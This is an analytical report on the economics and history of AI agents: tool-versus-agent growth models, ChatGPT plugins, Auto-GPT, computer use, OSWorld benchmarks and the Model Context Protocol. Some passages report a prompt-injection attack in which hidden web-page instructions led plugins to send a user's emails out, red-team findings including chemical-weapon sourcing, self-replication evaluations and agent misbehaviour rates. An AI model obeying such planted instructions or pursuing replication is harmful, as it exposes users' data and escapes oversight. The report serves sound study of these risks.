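### An economy of tools and an economy of agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates what agents might be worth to a whole economy. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace workers and researchers. Both worlds start in 2025 with the same output, capital, population and technology.

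In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α),

where K is capital, A is technology, H is the number of human workers and α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. In Agent World, output is

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ω × N))^(1 − α),

where N is the number of AI agents and ω is the number of human workers that each agent can replace. Technology improves through research. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while in Agent World the agents also do research themselves. Their number grows with investment in computing hardware, and later it can grow even faster as computing becomes cheaper.

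Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain values at random each time. Average annual growth was 5.8% in Agent World, 2.0% in Tool World and 1.8% in an economy without the additional AI. Tool World grew faster than Agent World in only about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points on average. In those runs, the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power.

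The average gap depends heavily on a few runs with very high growth. The median gap was 2.6 percentage points. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but at the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be only about 1.7 times as large.

Much of Agent World's faster growth follows from how the two worlds are defined. In Tool World, the number of people limits growth, and the human population grows by less than 1% a year. In Agent World, companies can add workers by buying computers. Sytsma calls the faster growth "unsurprising" for this reason.

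The model's ranges for AI's abilities also favour agents. The best tool adds the equivalent of 0.9 of a researcher to each human researcher, while even the weakest agent equals a whole person, and companies can make more agents. Tools also raise output only by speeding up research, so a tool that helped every accountant work twice as fast would not directly raise production.

Sytsma also assumes that AI developers have solved safety and control, and that the economy adapts without mass unemployment or political resistance. The model therefore estimates the economic cost of giving up agents, but not whether agents would be worth their risks. To make up for the growth lost by 2045, the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times annual GDP in 2025, depending on how cautious society is. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if limiting AI to tools would prevent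 a catastrophe.

Growth was also only slightly faster in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce. The largest gains came when their share passed 90%. Runs with that many agents probably also had cheap, efficient ones, so the high share itself may not have caused the gains. Still, the model gives little reason to expect large economic gains from a few agents with limited autonomy.

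*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023; revised 2025) uses a different model and similarly finds that total output is higher with an autonomous AI than with a non-autonomous one. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and take difficult problems to experts. An autonomous AI can do the routine work or give expert help, while a non-autonomous one can only give help.

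However, the least knowledgeable people gain more from an AI that only advises, because it gives them cheap expertise without competing for their jobs. Limits on autonomy could therefore attract political support even if they shrank the economy. The model also omits some of the harm that autonomy can cause. In the model, an AI that fails just leaves a problem unsolved, whereas a real agent might also delete a database.

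Neither model directly tests the value premise. A more productive economy doesn't guarantee higher profits for companies that sell agents, because competition could pass most of the gain on to customers. Actual revenue is a better test of what agents are worth to the companies that build them.

### Can services and advice provide most of the value?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes one of the main arguments against the idea that economic demand leads to general agents. He argues that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every ability an AI could have. A collection of specialised systems could provide all these services and develop new ones, so there would be little practical reason to build one general agent that modifies itself. Separate systems would also be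 easier to test and could check one another's work.

Drexler's argument is a good objection to the idea that the market demands an all-purpose artificial mind, but it is compatible with strong demand for AI that acts. He explicitly includes stable agents among the useful services, and a specialised system that can book flights and pay for them is still an agent.

Drexler also disputes the idea that human oversight must slow AI research. People who take part in each step may cause delays, he argues, but those who set goals or monitor the work from outside needn't hold up research on basic AI technology. Amdahl's law therefore gives no reason to remove every form of oversight. But his argument expressly excludes applications in the outside world, and an agent that sends payments is one.

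In applications, he expects the value of letting an AI act rather than advise to depend on the decision. In trading and missile defence, the need for speed favours giving control to AI. In long-term strategy, quality matters more than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. In engineering design, human involvement is useful because it helps the system learn what people want. A home buyer may gladly let an AI fill in forms but still want to choose the house.

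Supervision may also become cheaper without disappearing. If thousands of agents share what they learn, a person can correct an unfamiliar mistake once for all of them. Drexler uses this to explain how a supervision burden that would be intolerable for one independent agent could become acceptable across a large fleet. Under the break-even rule, supervision that costs less per action is worth keeping for longer.

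The computer scientist Boaz Barak objected instead to the idea that intelligence and agency must go together. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compared a language model to a forklift, which makes its driver stronger without having goals of its own. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power behind a system such as a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4 would go into training the underlying model to predict text, and that it would take only a little further training and some instructions to turn that model into an agent. He argued that training on such a scale would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a reward at every step.

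If Barak is right, most of a system's intelligence can come from a model that isn't an agent, which weakens Branwen's claim that agents will be smarter. But the 99.9% is a rough figure for 2023 models, and the share would fall if companies did more of their training by rewarding successful actions.

Barak's argument does little to weaken the claim that agents will be worth more. He says that he doesn't expect tool AIs alone to provide the same economic benefits. His comparison of a model to a forklift also supports the premise that tools can be converted into agents, since a company that has already paid for the model needs only a cheap addition to make it act. One commenter replied that such models are very easy to turn into agents and that competition pushes companies to do so.

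### Cheap checks and ruinous errors

An adviser may be nearly as valuable as an agent when a person can check and use its output in seconds. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely adopted AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could judge quickly. If a check costs one cent and the other illustrative numbers stay the same, review by a careful person is worth paying for whenever an error would cost more than about $11.

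But checks that are easy to run can also favour agents. An agent can run the same automatic tests on code as a programmer can, and correct its mistakes before anyone sees them. This lowers the error rate and makes human review less valuable. It works only if the tests are good, and Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots and create false confidence.

The risk of a ruinous error is a stronger reason to keep a person involved. If one wrong action could cost $100 million, a $1 review that catches 90% of errors is worth its cost unless the chance of an error is below about one in 90 million. Ordinary testing can't establish a rate that low, because a standard statistical rule of thumb implies that a company would need about 270 million independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident of it.

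A firm may be less cautious than this calculation suggests. If it has only $10 million in assets, it can't pay the rest of a $100 million loss, so it has a financial reason to stop reviewing at an error rate ten times higher than the calculation implies. Its owners may still keep the reviewer because they don't want to lose the business. Otherwise, the people who would bear the remaining $90 million need another way to make the firm careful, such as a legal requirement or compulsory insurance.

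## Plugins and code execution added to finished models

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it could only produce text. On 23 March 2023, the company announced plugins, which let the chatbot look up flights, order groceries or run code. By mid-2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and outside programmers had attached tools to models that people were already using. These cases are a good test of the conversion premise, the claim that a developer can release a model to give advice and later cheaply enable it to take actions.

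### How a ChatGPT plugin worked

To offer a plugin, a company had to put two text files online. The first, the manifest, gave the plugin's name, the login method, a contact address and two descriptions, one for people and one for the model. It also linked to the second file, which described the requests the company's service accepted and the inputs each one needed. Users chose plugins at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT then added those plugins' documentation to the text the model read.

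*I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023) describes a plugin that Willison had working a day after the announcement. It connected ChatGPT to Datasette, his free program for publishing databases online. In one test, he asked for the most popular Datasette add-ons. The model wrote a database query for the five with the most stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ChatGPT sent the query to the Datasette website, which returned the names and star counts, and the model turned these into a readable list.

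The model could already use the query language, so most of the plugin's description was a warning against a type of command that Datasette doesn't allow. Willison had never used the format required for the second file, so he asked ChatGPT to write a first draft.

The plugin was easy to build but unreliable. A couple of times, the model looked up the answer in the database and then made one up. Willison suspected ChatGPT was cutting off long results and the model was inventing the missing part. He considered this an extremely serious problem for a database tool and couldn't promise that better instructions would fully solve it.

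### Code Interpreter

OpenAI supplied two plugins of its own, a read-only web browser and Code Interpreter, which ran Python programs in a sandbox. A user could, for example, upload a spreadsheet of sales, ask for a chart and download the result. The session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so each program could build on the results of earlier ones.

In its first user studies, OpenAI found that Code Interpreter was especially useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files between formats. The company began offering it to all paying ChatGPT users on 6 July 2023, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). In late August, OpenAI included unlimited use of the feature, renamed Advanced Data Analysis, in a new subscription for businesses.

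### What OpenAI knew about demand and risk

OpenAI wrote in March 2023 that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch and that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called plugins "very experimental still" but "a heavily requested feature", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare*. The company cited its working paper, which found that language models with tools would probably have much greater economic effects than models without them.

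OpenAI's testers had found ways to use unprotected plugins to perform prompt injection, send fraudulent emails and spam, and get around safety restrictions. The company said it used these findings to restrict risky behaviour, and that they were one reason for giving people access gradually.

Some outside experts who tested GPT-4 before its release also tried it with tools. Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI's red team* that Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, gave the model access to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. OpenAI used the finding to prevent such results in the public version. Another tester, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, warned that plugins could lead to a world in which humans were "out of the loop".

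White's experiment supports the conversion premise, because a tester had attached useful tools to GPT-4 before the public could use it. But it also shows that OpenAI's pre-release tests covered at least some uses of tools, so the company had examined GPT-4 as more than a chatbot before adding plugins.

The testers were right about prompt injection. OpenAI began opening plugins to all paying users on 12 May 2023, and a week later Willison (2023) described a working attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. One plugin loaded a web page with hidden instructions. A second plugin then fetched the user's latest emails, and the first sent private information from them to an outside address.

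### Function calling

In June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling, which gave developers a more reliable way to connect its models to tools in their applications. The model writes a tool call, and the developer's code carries it out (Willison, 2023).

This feature required new weights. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company fine-tuned (further trained) new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to recognise when to call a function and to format the call correctly. Applications that used the general name "gpt-4" switched to the new version automatically two weeks later, but developers could keep the March version by specifying its date.

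OpenAI acknowledged that a tool's output could still make a model take unintended actions, and said it was working on the problem. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to ask users for confirmation before an application sent an email, posted something online or made a purchase. Although it had found evidence of a danger, OpenAI extended access with partial safeguards before it had a full solution. This is less cautious than the gradual route Karnofsky described, in which operators drop a check only after experience has shown that the process works.

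### Auto-GPT and other outside loops

Outside programmers built agents without waiting for OpenAI. Auto-GPT, a free program by a developer known as Significant Gravitas, prompted GPT-4 to divide a goal into smaller tasks, rank them, store them in a memory and carry them out, and gave it internet access. Davidson, Denain and colleagues note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub in April 2023, within seven weeks of GPT-4's release.

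Auto-GPT closely resembles the "master" program that Tallinn had described in 2011. Its developer could not have changed GPT-4's weights, which OpenAI kept on its own servers, so this is one of the clearest cases of an outsider turning a finished model into an agent. A company's restraint may not be enough to preserve a limit, because anyone who can send text to a model and read its replies can run it in a loop. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by putting protective measures in place before a model reaches a level of capability known to be dangerous.

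These early agents often performed poorly. Davidson and colleagues describe an evaluation of four agent designs on tasks that an AI might have to do to copy itself and survive without human help. The agents could generally do the easiest tasks, such as searching a computer's files for a password, but none could do harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet.

Agents built for a narrower purpose could do more than Auto-GPT, which was meant to pursue almost any goal. One research team connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, using a scaffold built for that particular laboratory. From a short request such as "Synthesize Ibuprofen", the system could look up a procedure, write code for a liquid-handling robot and prepare instructions for human helpers.

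### Which additions changed the weights

It is less clear whether OpenAI retrained its models for the original plugins. OpenAI described the third-party plugin mode as "an experimental model that knows when and how to use external plugins" and used similar words for browsing, which suggests further training. In an OpenAI forum discussion, *what chatgpt version do openai plugins use, please?* (Olga, 2023), users guessed from the internal name "text-davinci-002-plugins" that the first test version was a variant of GPT-3.5. Plugins ran on GPT-4 by the time they reached paying users, according to O'Reilly's *ChatGPT, Now with Plugins*.

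Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023 and connected it to Gmail, Google Drive, Maps and other services that September. Google said updates to the underlying model made these features possible, so Bard's weights had changed too.

Anthropic's Claude 3 is a clearer example of a tool feature added to finished models. Anthropic released the first Claude 3 models in March 2024, opened a public test of tool use a month later and made the feature generally available at the end of May. Developers used the same dated versions of the models throughout. However, Anthropic could have trained the models to use tools before releasing them, in which case it was making available an ability it had already paid to develop.

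| Addition | Time since release | Who added it | Did the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, first test | 16 weeks after ChatGPT | OpenAI, with other companies | Probably |
| Auto-GPT | Under 7 weeks after GPT-4 | An outside programmer | No |
| Function calling | 13 weeks after GPT-4 | OpenAI | Yes |
| Code Interpreter for paying users | 16 weeks after GPT-4 | OpenAI | Unclear |
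| Bard's connections to Google services | 26 weeks after Bard | Google | Yes |
| Claude 3 tool use, public test | 4 weeks after Claude 3 | Anthropic | No |

Every addition in the table came within about six months. The models' weights did not always stay the same, because companies often fine-tuned a model to make its tool calls reliable. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning for the improvements they studied typically took less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. These estimates leave out staff time and the cost of building a product. Even so, the cost of fine-tuning was hardly an obstacle for a company that already had a capable model.

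### How much tools improve a model's answers

Davidson and colleagues measured the benefit of tools and other additions by asking how much extra training would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with a tool, and a model without the tool would need C′ to match it. The "compute-equivalent gain" is then

C′ / C.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. It did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ calculations and Toolformer's about 1.5 × 10²², so on those tests the tools helped at least as much as a twentyfold increase in training computation. The tools, including the translator, brought no significant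 improvement in translation.

The survey gives a figure for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a browser. Giving the model eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing helped more than making it about 13 times larger. This is a less direct measure of what tools add, because it compares more and less browsing practice rather than models with and without a browser.

In a third example, which needed no fine-tuning, a scaffold called LATS let GPT-3.5 test its code, reflect on failures and explore several solutions. GPT-3.5 with LATS did better on a set of programming problems than GPT-4 did with only a basic prompt, although training GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much computing. But LATS used about 80 times as much computing per problem as a simple answer would, so much of the gain may have come from extra computing rather than from the ability to act. In another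 study in the survey, a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and a fine-tuned copy chose the best. Without any outside tools, this improved results more than a 26-fold increase in training would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate, but they considered the estimates informative as a group. A large gain on one test doesn't mean a model is that much better overall. A calculator, for example, helps mainly with arithmetic.

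Developers later reported results for the same model with and without tools. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved 88.9% of the problems in that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition, without tools and 98.4% when it could run Python. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, it scored 20.3% without tools and 24.9% with Python and a browser. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on the same exam without tools and 45.8% with web search and code execution.

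Python therefore eliminated about 86% of o3's errors in the competition, but Python and browsing together eliminated only about 6% of its errors on the exam. Tools eliminated about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the exam. Tools helped most when ordinary software could do the difficult part, such as checking thousands of cases exactly, and less when the model first had to understand a specialised question. OpenAI had also trained o3 to decide when to use tools, so they may have helped it more than they would help an older chatbot.

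These results partly support the claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agency improves thinking as well as action. Models give better answers when they can search, calculate and test their work, but the improvement may come from the information or the software rather than from the model's freedom to choose. Davidson and colleagues discuss a system that automatically looks up passages similar to the text the model is working on, so the model never decides whether to search. On one dataset, this improved performance as much as a 43-fold increase in training would, while on two others it made almost no difference. Automatic lookup can therefore provide some of the benefits of a search tool without the autonomy.

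### Why third-party plugins failed

The plugin store did not succeed, despite better answers and strong demand. According to *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, a set of notes from 2023, Altman thought that plugins other than browsing lacked "product-market fit", meaning that too few people found them useful enough to keep using. He suggested that many companies that thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* reported that OpenAI later asked for the notes to be taken down.

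Willison, similarly, was using browsing and Code Interpreter every day in June 2023 but had not found a third-party plugin he kept using. Rickard, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, suggested that GPT-4 often picked the wrong plugin or failed to reliably make several calls in a row. He also thought chat was a poor way to use many services, since people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website.

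These explanations have different implications for commercial pressure. If the models were too unreliable, better ones would make plugins more valuable, and the pressure to add them would return. If people simply prefer to book a table by clicking on a restaurant's website, even an agent that makes no mistakes has little to offer. The evidence from 2023 can't separate the two explanations, because the models were unreliable and the chat format was awkward.

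In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people could make without writing code, and removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen. Just before Christmas, it emailed developers asking them to turn their plugins into GPTs. Some objected that plugins could do more than GPTs. Gizmodo suggested that security may have been part of the reason for the change, since researchers had found that plugins could expose users' chat histories and personal information.

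OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024, less than a year after announcing plugins, and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its forum. The store had offered just over 1,000 plugins, by OpenAI's count, while people had already made hundreds of thousands of GPTs. These numbers reflect how easy the products were to make more than how much people used them, and a GPT could consist of only instructions.

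Browsing and Code Interpreter outlasted the plugin store. Both mainly helped ChatGPT give better answers, whereas some third-party plugins let it place orders or make bookings. So in 2023, the commercial case for tools that improved answers was stronger than the case for tools that acted in the outside world. The comparison is imperfect because many third-party plugins also only looked things up, and OpenAI could build its own tools more closely into the product.

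After plugins ended, ChatGPT could still call outside services through GPTs, and OpenAI told developers that much of the setup was similar. In late 2026, the company was retiring custom GPTs as well, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. It was moving their creators to a new product, also called plugins, which combines reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps.

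## Computer use, browsing agents and tool-connection protocols

A ChatGPT plugin connected one service to one chatbot, and the service's owner had to write files for it. In October and November 2024, Anthropic introduced two broader ways to connect a model to other software. Computer use lets a model operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, so nobody has to write a connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets a service's owner write one connector for many AI applications.

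### Operating a computer through the screen

Computer use uses the same loop as any other tool call. The scaffold takes a screenshot and adds the image to the conversation. The model then writes a tool call, such as a click at a point 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 210 from the top. The scaffold clicks there, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. Filling in a short web form might take a dozen rounds of clicking on boxes, typing, checking that the text appeared and scrolling down.

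Anthropic released a test version of computer use for developers on 22 October 2024, together with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model has to count pixels across and down a screenshot to click in the right place, and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training in this skill as critical. The company trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety reasons. The researchers were surprised by how quickly Claude learned to use other software.

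The early version was slow and made many mistakes. Claude saw a series of still images rather than a video, so it could miss brief notifications. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude once stopped a long screen recording by accident and lost the footage. Another time, it broke off a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

OSWorld tests whether a model can complete tasks on a real desktop. Working from screenshots alone, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks, while the next best model completed 7.7% and people generally complete 70–75%. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) gives the next best model's score as 7.8% and reports that Claude reached 22.0% when it could take more steps.

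Letting a model take more steps can improve its results without any change to its weights. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces official results from a corrected version of the OSWorld test, including scores for the same models under different step limits. OpenAI's first computer-use product ran on the model computer-use-preview.

| Model | Up to 15 steps | Up to 50 steps | Up to 100 steps |
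|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Most of these figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little. All four models did much better with 50 steps than with 15, but only o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved further with 100. A company gains from letting an agent work longer only if the agent can use the extra steps.

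By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% on this test, well above the human range. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which could also write code, had scored 90.2%. But the tasks typically take a person only about two minutes.

### Longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced these short tasks with 108 longer ones that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the correct amount among messy receipts, check the order against email and bank records, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

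Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the original study, fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They seldom had trouble with the mouse or keyboard. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors.

Scores have risen since June. In late November 2026, the highest score Steel.dev listed was for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which completed 32.0% of tasks in full. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but with modified tasks and grading. Companies often publish a higher partial score, the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a partial score of 72.6% for that model on the tasks that work without internet access, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

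An agent can pass most checkpoints and still fail most tasks, because each task has about 27 checkpoints. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each one would complete only a quarter of the tasks. In practice, failures cluster in certain tasks. When Snorkel AI, which co-wrote the test, ran Claude Opus 5, the model got a partial score of 68.3% and completed 31.4% of tasks in full. It would have completed almost none if its failures had been spread evenly over all the checkpoints. A customer who knows which tasks an agent does well can therefore get much more from it than they would expect from its average score.

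The value of these agents also depends on their cost. According to Steel.dev's figures, running Claude Opus 4.7 on the whole test cost about $3,870. It completed 15 of the 108 tasks, at about $258 per completed task. A later agent from Simular cost $15.70 per task attempted and completed 28.25% of them, or about $56 per completed task. At an illustrative wage of $30 an hour, a person's time for the median task would cost about $48. The runs may have used different versions of the test, and the figures exclude the cost of finding wrong results. Still, an agent's cost per completed task fell from more than five times a person's to roughly the same.

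### Operator, ChatGPT agent and the browsers of 2025

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, at first to American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers. A user could ask it to order groceries, watch it search a shop's website and fill the basket, and then confirm the order. The user took over to enter passwords and payment details. OpenAI built Operator's model by training GPT-4o further to operate screens. Yutori lists the developer version as a specialised model.

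ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and soon replaced Operator. It gave the model a virtual computer with a visual browser, a text-only browser and a command line, and access to connected services such as Gmail. The model could read a long page as text, process the data with a program and use the mouse only where a website required it. In 2023, ChatGPT's browser could only fetch pages.

Google's Project Mariner also ran on remote machines. It opened in May 2025 to US subscribers on the company's most expensive plan. Other products worked in the browser on the user's own computer. Perplexity launched its Comet browser in July, Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers in August, and OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October.

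An agent in the user's own browser may already be signed in to their email, bank and work accounts, while an agent in a remote browser has no access to them until the user signs in. Having this access from the start makes the agent far more useful, because most errands require an account, but it also increases the damage that a mistake or a prompt injection can do. A description of the agent's tools would not show this difference, because the tool is a browser in both cases.

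None of these products needed the cooperation of the websites they visited, an advantage OpenAI still promoted in 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that GPT-6 Astra navigates software much as a person does, so developers don't have to build a connection for every application.

### Was it safer to release computer use early?

Anthropic gave a safety reason for releasing computer use while it still worked badly. It assigns its models to AI Safety Levels, which determine the safeguards they need. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at Level 2, below the levels for models that present catastrophic risks. Anthropic argued that computer use mainly helps a model apply skills it already has, but might make a future Level 3 or 4 model more dangerous. The company thought it was probably better to start dealing with the problems at Level 2 than to first add computer use to a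 model with much more serious risks.

Anthropic released the feature partly to gain experience of its risks, which reverses the order Karnofsky had recommended. That approach is easier to defend when mistakes are likely to be small. Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks, and it built classifiers to detect when someone is using the feature and whether harm is occurring.

The argument compares releasing computer use early with releasing it late, so it assumes that powerful models will get the feature eventually. It gives no reason to prefer an early release to none. A developer could also use the same reasoning to justify each new tool in turn, because this year's model is nearly always weaker than next year's.

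Anthropic's safety levels could provide a stopping point if the company reconsidered computer use whenever a model reached a higher level. The period of low stakes lasted only seven months, from the first test of computer use to the May 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's first model with Level 3 safeguards. The company continued to offer computer use after that release.

To show that early release improved safety, Anthropic would need evidence that customers found problems its own testers had missed, and that fixes were ready before much stronger models arrived. Its case would be stronger if it had also restricted the feature when it could not fix a problem. If the same weaknesses persisted while agents gained access to more accounts, early release would look more like a precedent that made later releases seem normal.

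Defences against prompt injection have improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic tested browser agents running Claude Opus 5 on 129 attack scenarios, and none of the attacks succeeded when the company's extra defences were on. Without those defences, 3.7% succeeded. One defence scans incoming material for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and another blocks dangerous actions. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

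Zero successes in 129 trials is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if real attacks resemble the tests. An attacker who plants text on a busy website gets many more than 129 attempts. The results also don't show that early release caused the improvement, because Anthropic could have staged the same attacks internally without releasing the feature. A public record of attacks that customers reported first, and of the changes that followed, would be much better evidence.

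Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. OpenAI tested this with computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, failed 22.0% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. With an automatic reviewer that OpenAI normally provides in some products, the rates fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. Because OpenAI chose difficult tasks, the rates don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

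The improvement came when the stakes were already high, since OpenAI classifies Astra's hacking ability as Critical, the top category in its safety framework. OpenAI had more than a year and a half of experience with computer use before it gave the feature to a model this dangerous, which is roughly what Anthropic's argument recommends. But it had also been selling a model that failed more than a fifth of these tests without the reviewer.

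Early release was also in Anthropic's commercial interest. According to Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first frontier model to offer computer use in a public test, and companies such as DoorDash and Replit had already begun to try it. The safety argument for early release may have been sincere, but it deserves closer scrutiny because it supported what the company already had reason to do. There is good evidence so far that the defences improved, but little that early release caused the improvement. The release more clearly set a precedent, since Anthropic kept the feature when its models reached a higher safety level.

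### How the Model Context Protocol works

MCP divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. A host is the AI application, such as the Claude Desktop app. A server is a program that makes a service available to the application, and it may run on the user's computer or elsewhere. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that communicates only with that server.

Suppose a user asks Claude to find the notes from a meeting in Google Drive and post a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The host gets the tool descriptions from the Drive and Slack servers. When the model calls the Drive search tool, the host checks whether the user's settings allow the search, and the Drive client passes the call to the Drive server. The model's later call to post the summary reaches Slack the same way.

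Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, notes that servers can supply resources (content to add to the prompt) and ready-made prompts with blanks to fill in, as well as tools. According to the protocol's documentation, a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full conversation and enforces the rules on permission and consent.

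Without a standard, every application needs its own connector for each service. Ten applications and 100 services then need

10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors.

With MCP, each application and each service has to implement the standard only once, which takes

10 + 100 = 110 implementations.

The standard also reduces the work of adding new services and applications. The owner of a new service writes one server instead of ten connectors, and the developer of a new application can connect to all 100 services after implementing the standard once. The actual saving is smaller, because not every application needs every service and a standard connector doesn't determine who may log in or what they may do.

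A company saves no work if it is the only one using MCP, because connecting one application to 100 services takes 100 connectors without MCP and 101 implementations with it. Anthropic therefore stood to gain much more if other companies also adopted MCP, which may help explain why it made the standard free for anyone to use.

Computer use needs even fewer implementations, since the ten applications each need a way to operate a screen and the 100 services need nothing new. But the model has to navigate the software on every task. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in *OSWorld 2.0*. A well-designed connector may replace a long series of clicks with a single call.

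Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the standard mainly as a way to give models information so they would produce better, more relevant responses, which is close to a description of tool AI. But the ready-made servers Anthropic released with it included one for Puppeteer, a program that controls a web browser. The protocol handles requests to read a file and to delete one in much the same way, and leaves the host to treat them differently.

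### Who adopted it and who controls it

OpenAI adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a rival's standard, on 25 March 2025, and Google did the same on 9 April, according to press reports cited in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and several programming tools supported MCP, and there were 10,000 active servers, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2025).

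That month, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. In 2026, it announced 97 new members. Its governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project keeps control of its own technical direction.

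The Model Context Protocol's Core Maintainers make its technical decisions and meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Under the protocol's governance rules, Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers. The Core Maintainers can change the rules by a recorded vote after at least five days of public comment, but changes also require approval from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

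Anthropic no longer owns the project, but people connected with the company still lead it. David Soria Parra, one of the two Lead Maintainers, helped create MCP at Anthropic. The other, Den Delimarsky, was an Anthropic employee when he took the post in April 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026). The wider project has more than 2,500 contributors, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

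Early MCP servers usually ran on the same computer as the application and kept a continuous connection to it. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes a major revision that removed this connection. Each request now contains all the information needed to answer it, so a large service can spread requests over many machines. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) explains that the maintainers have since planned two new versions a year.

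Some recent additions increase autonomy as well as access. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has added support for running tasks in the background and asking the user questions partway through a job, so that Claude can work longer with less supervision. Anthropic and a first group of scientific laboratories and manufacturers have also begun testing the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices.

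### Tools that the model's developer did not choose

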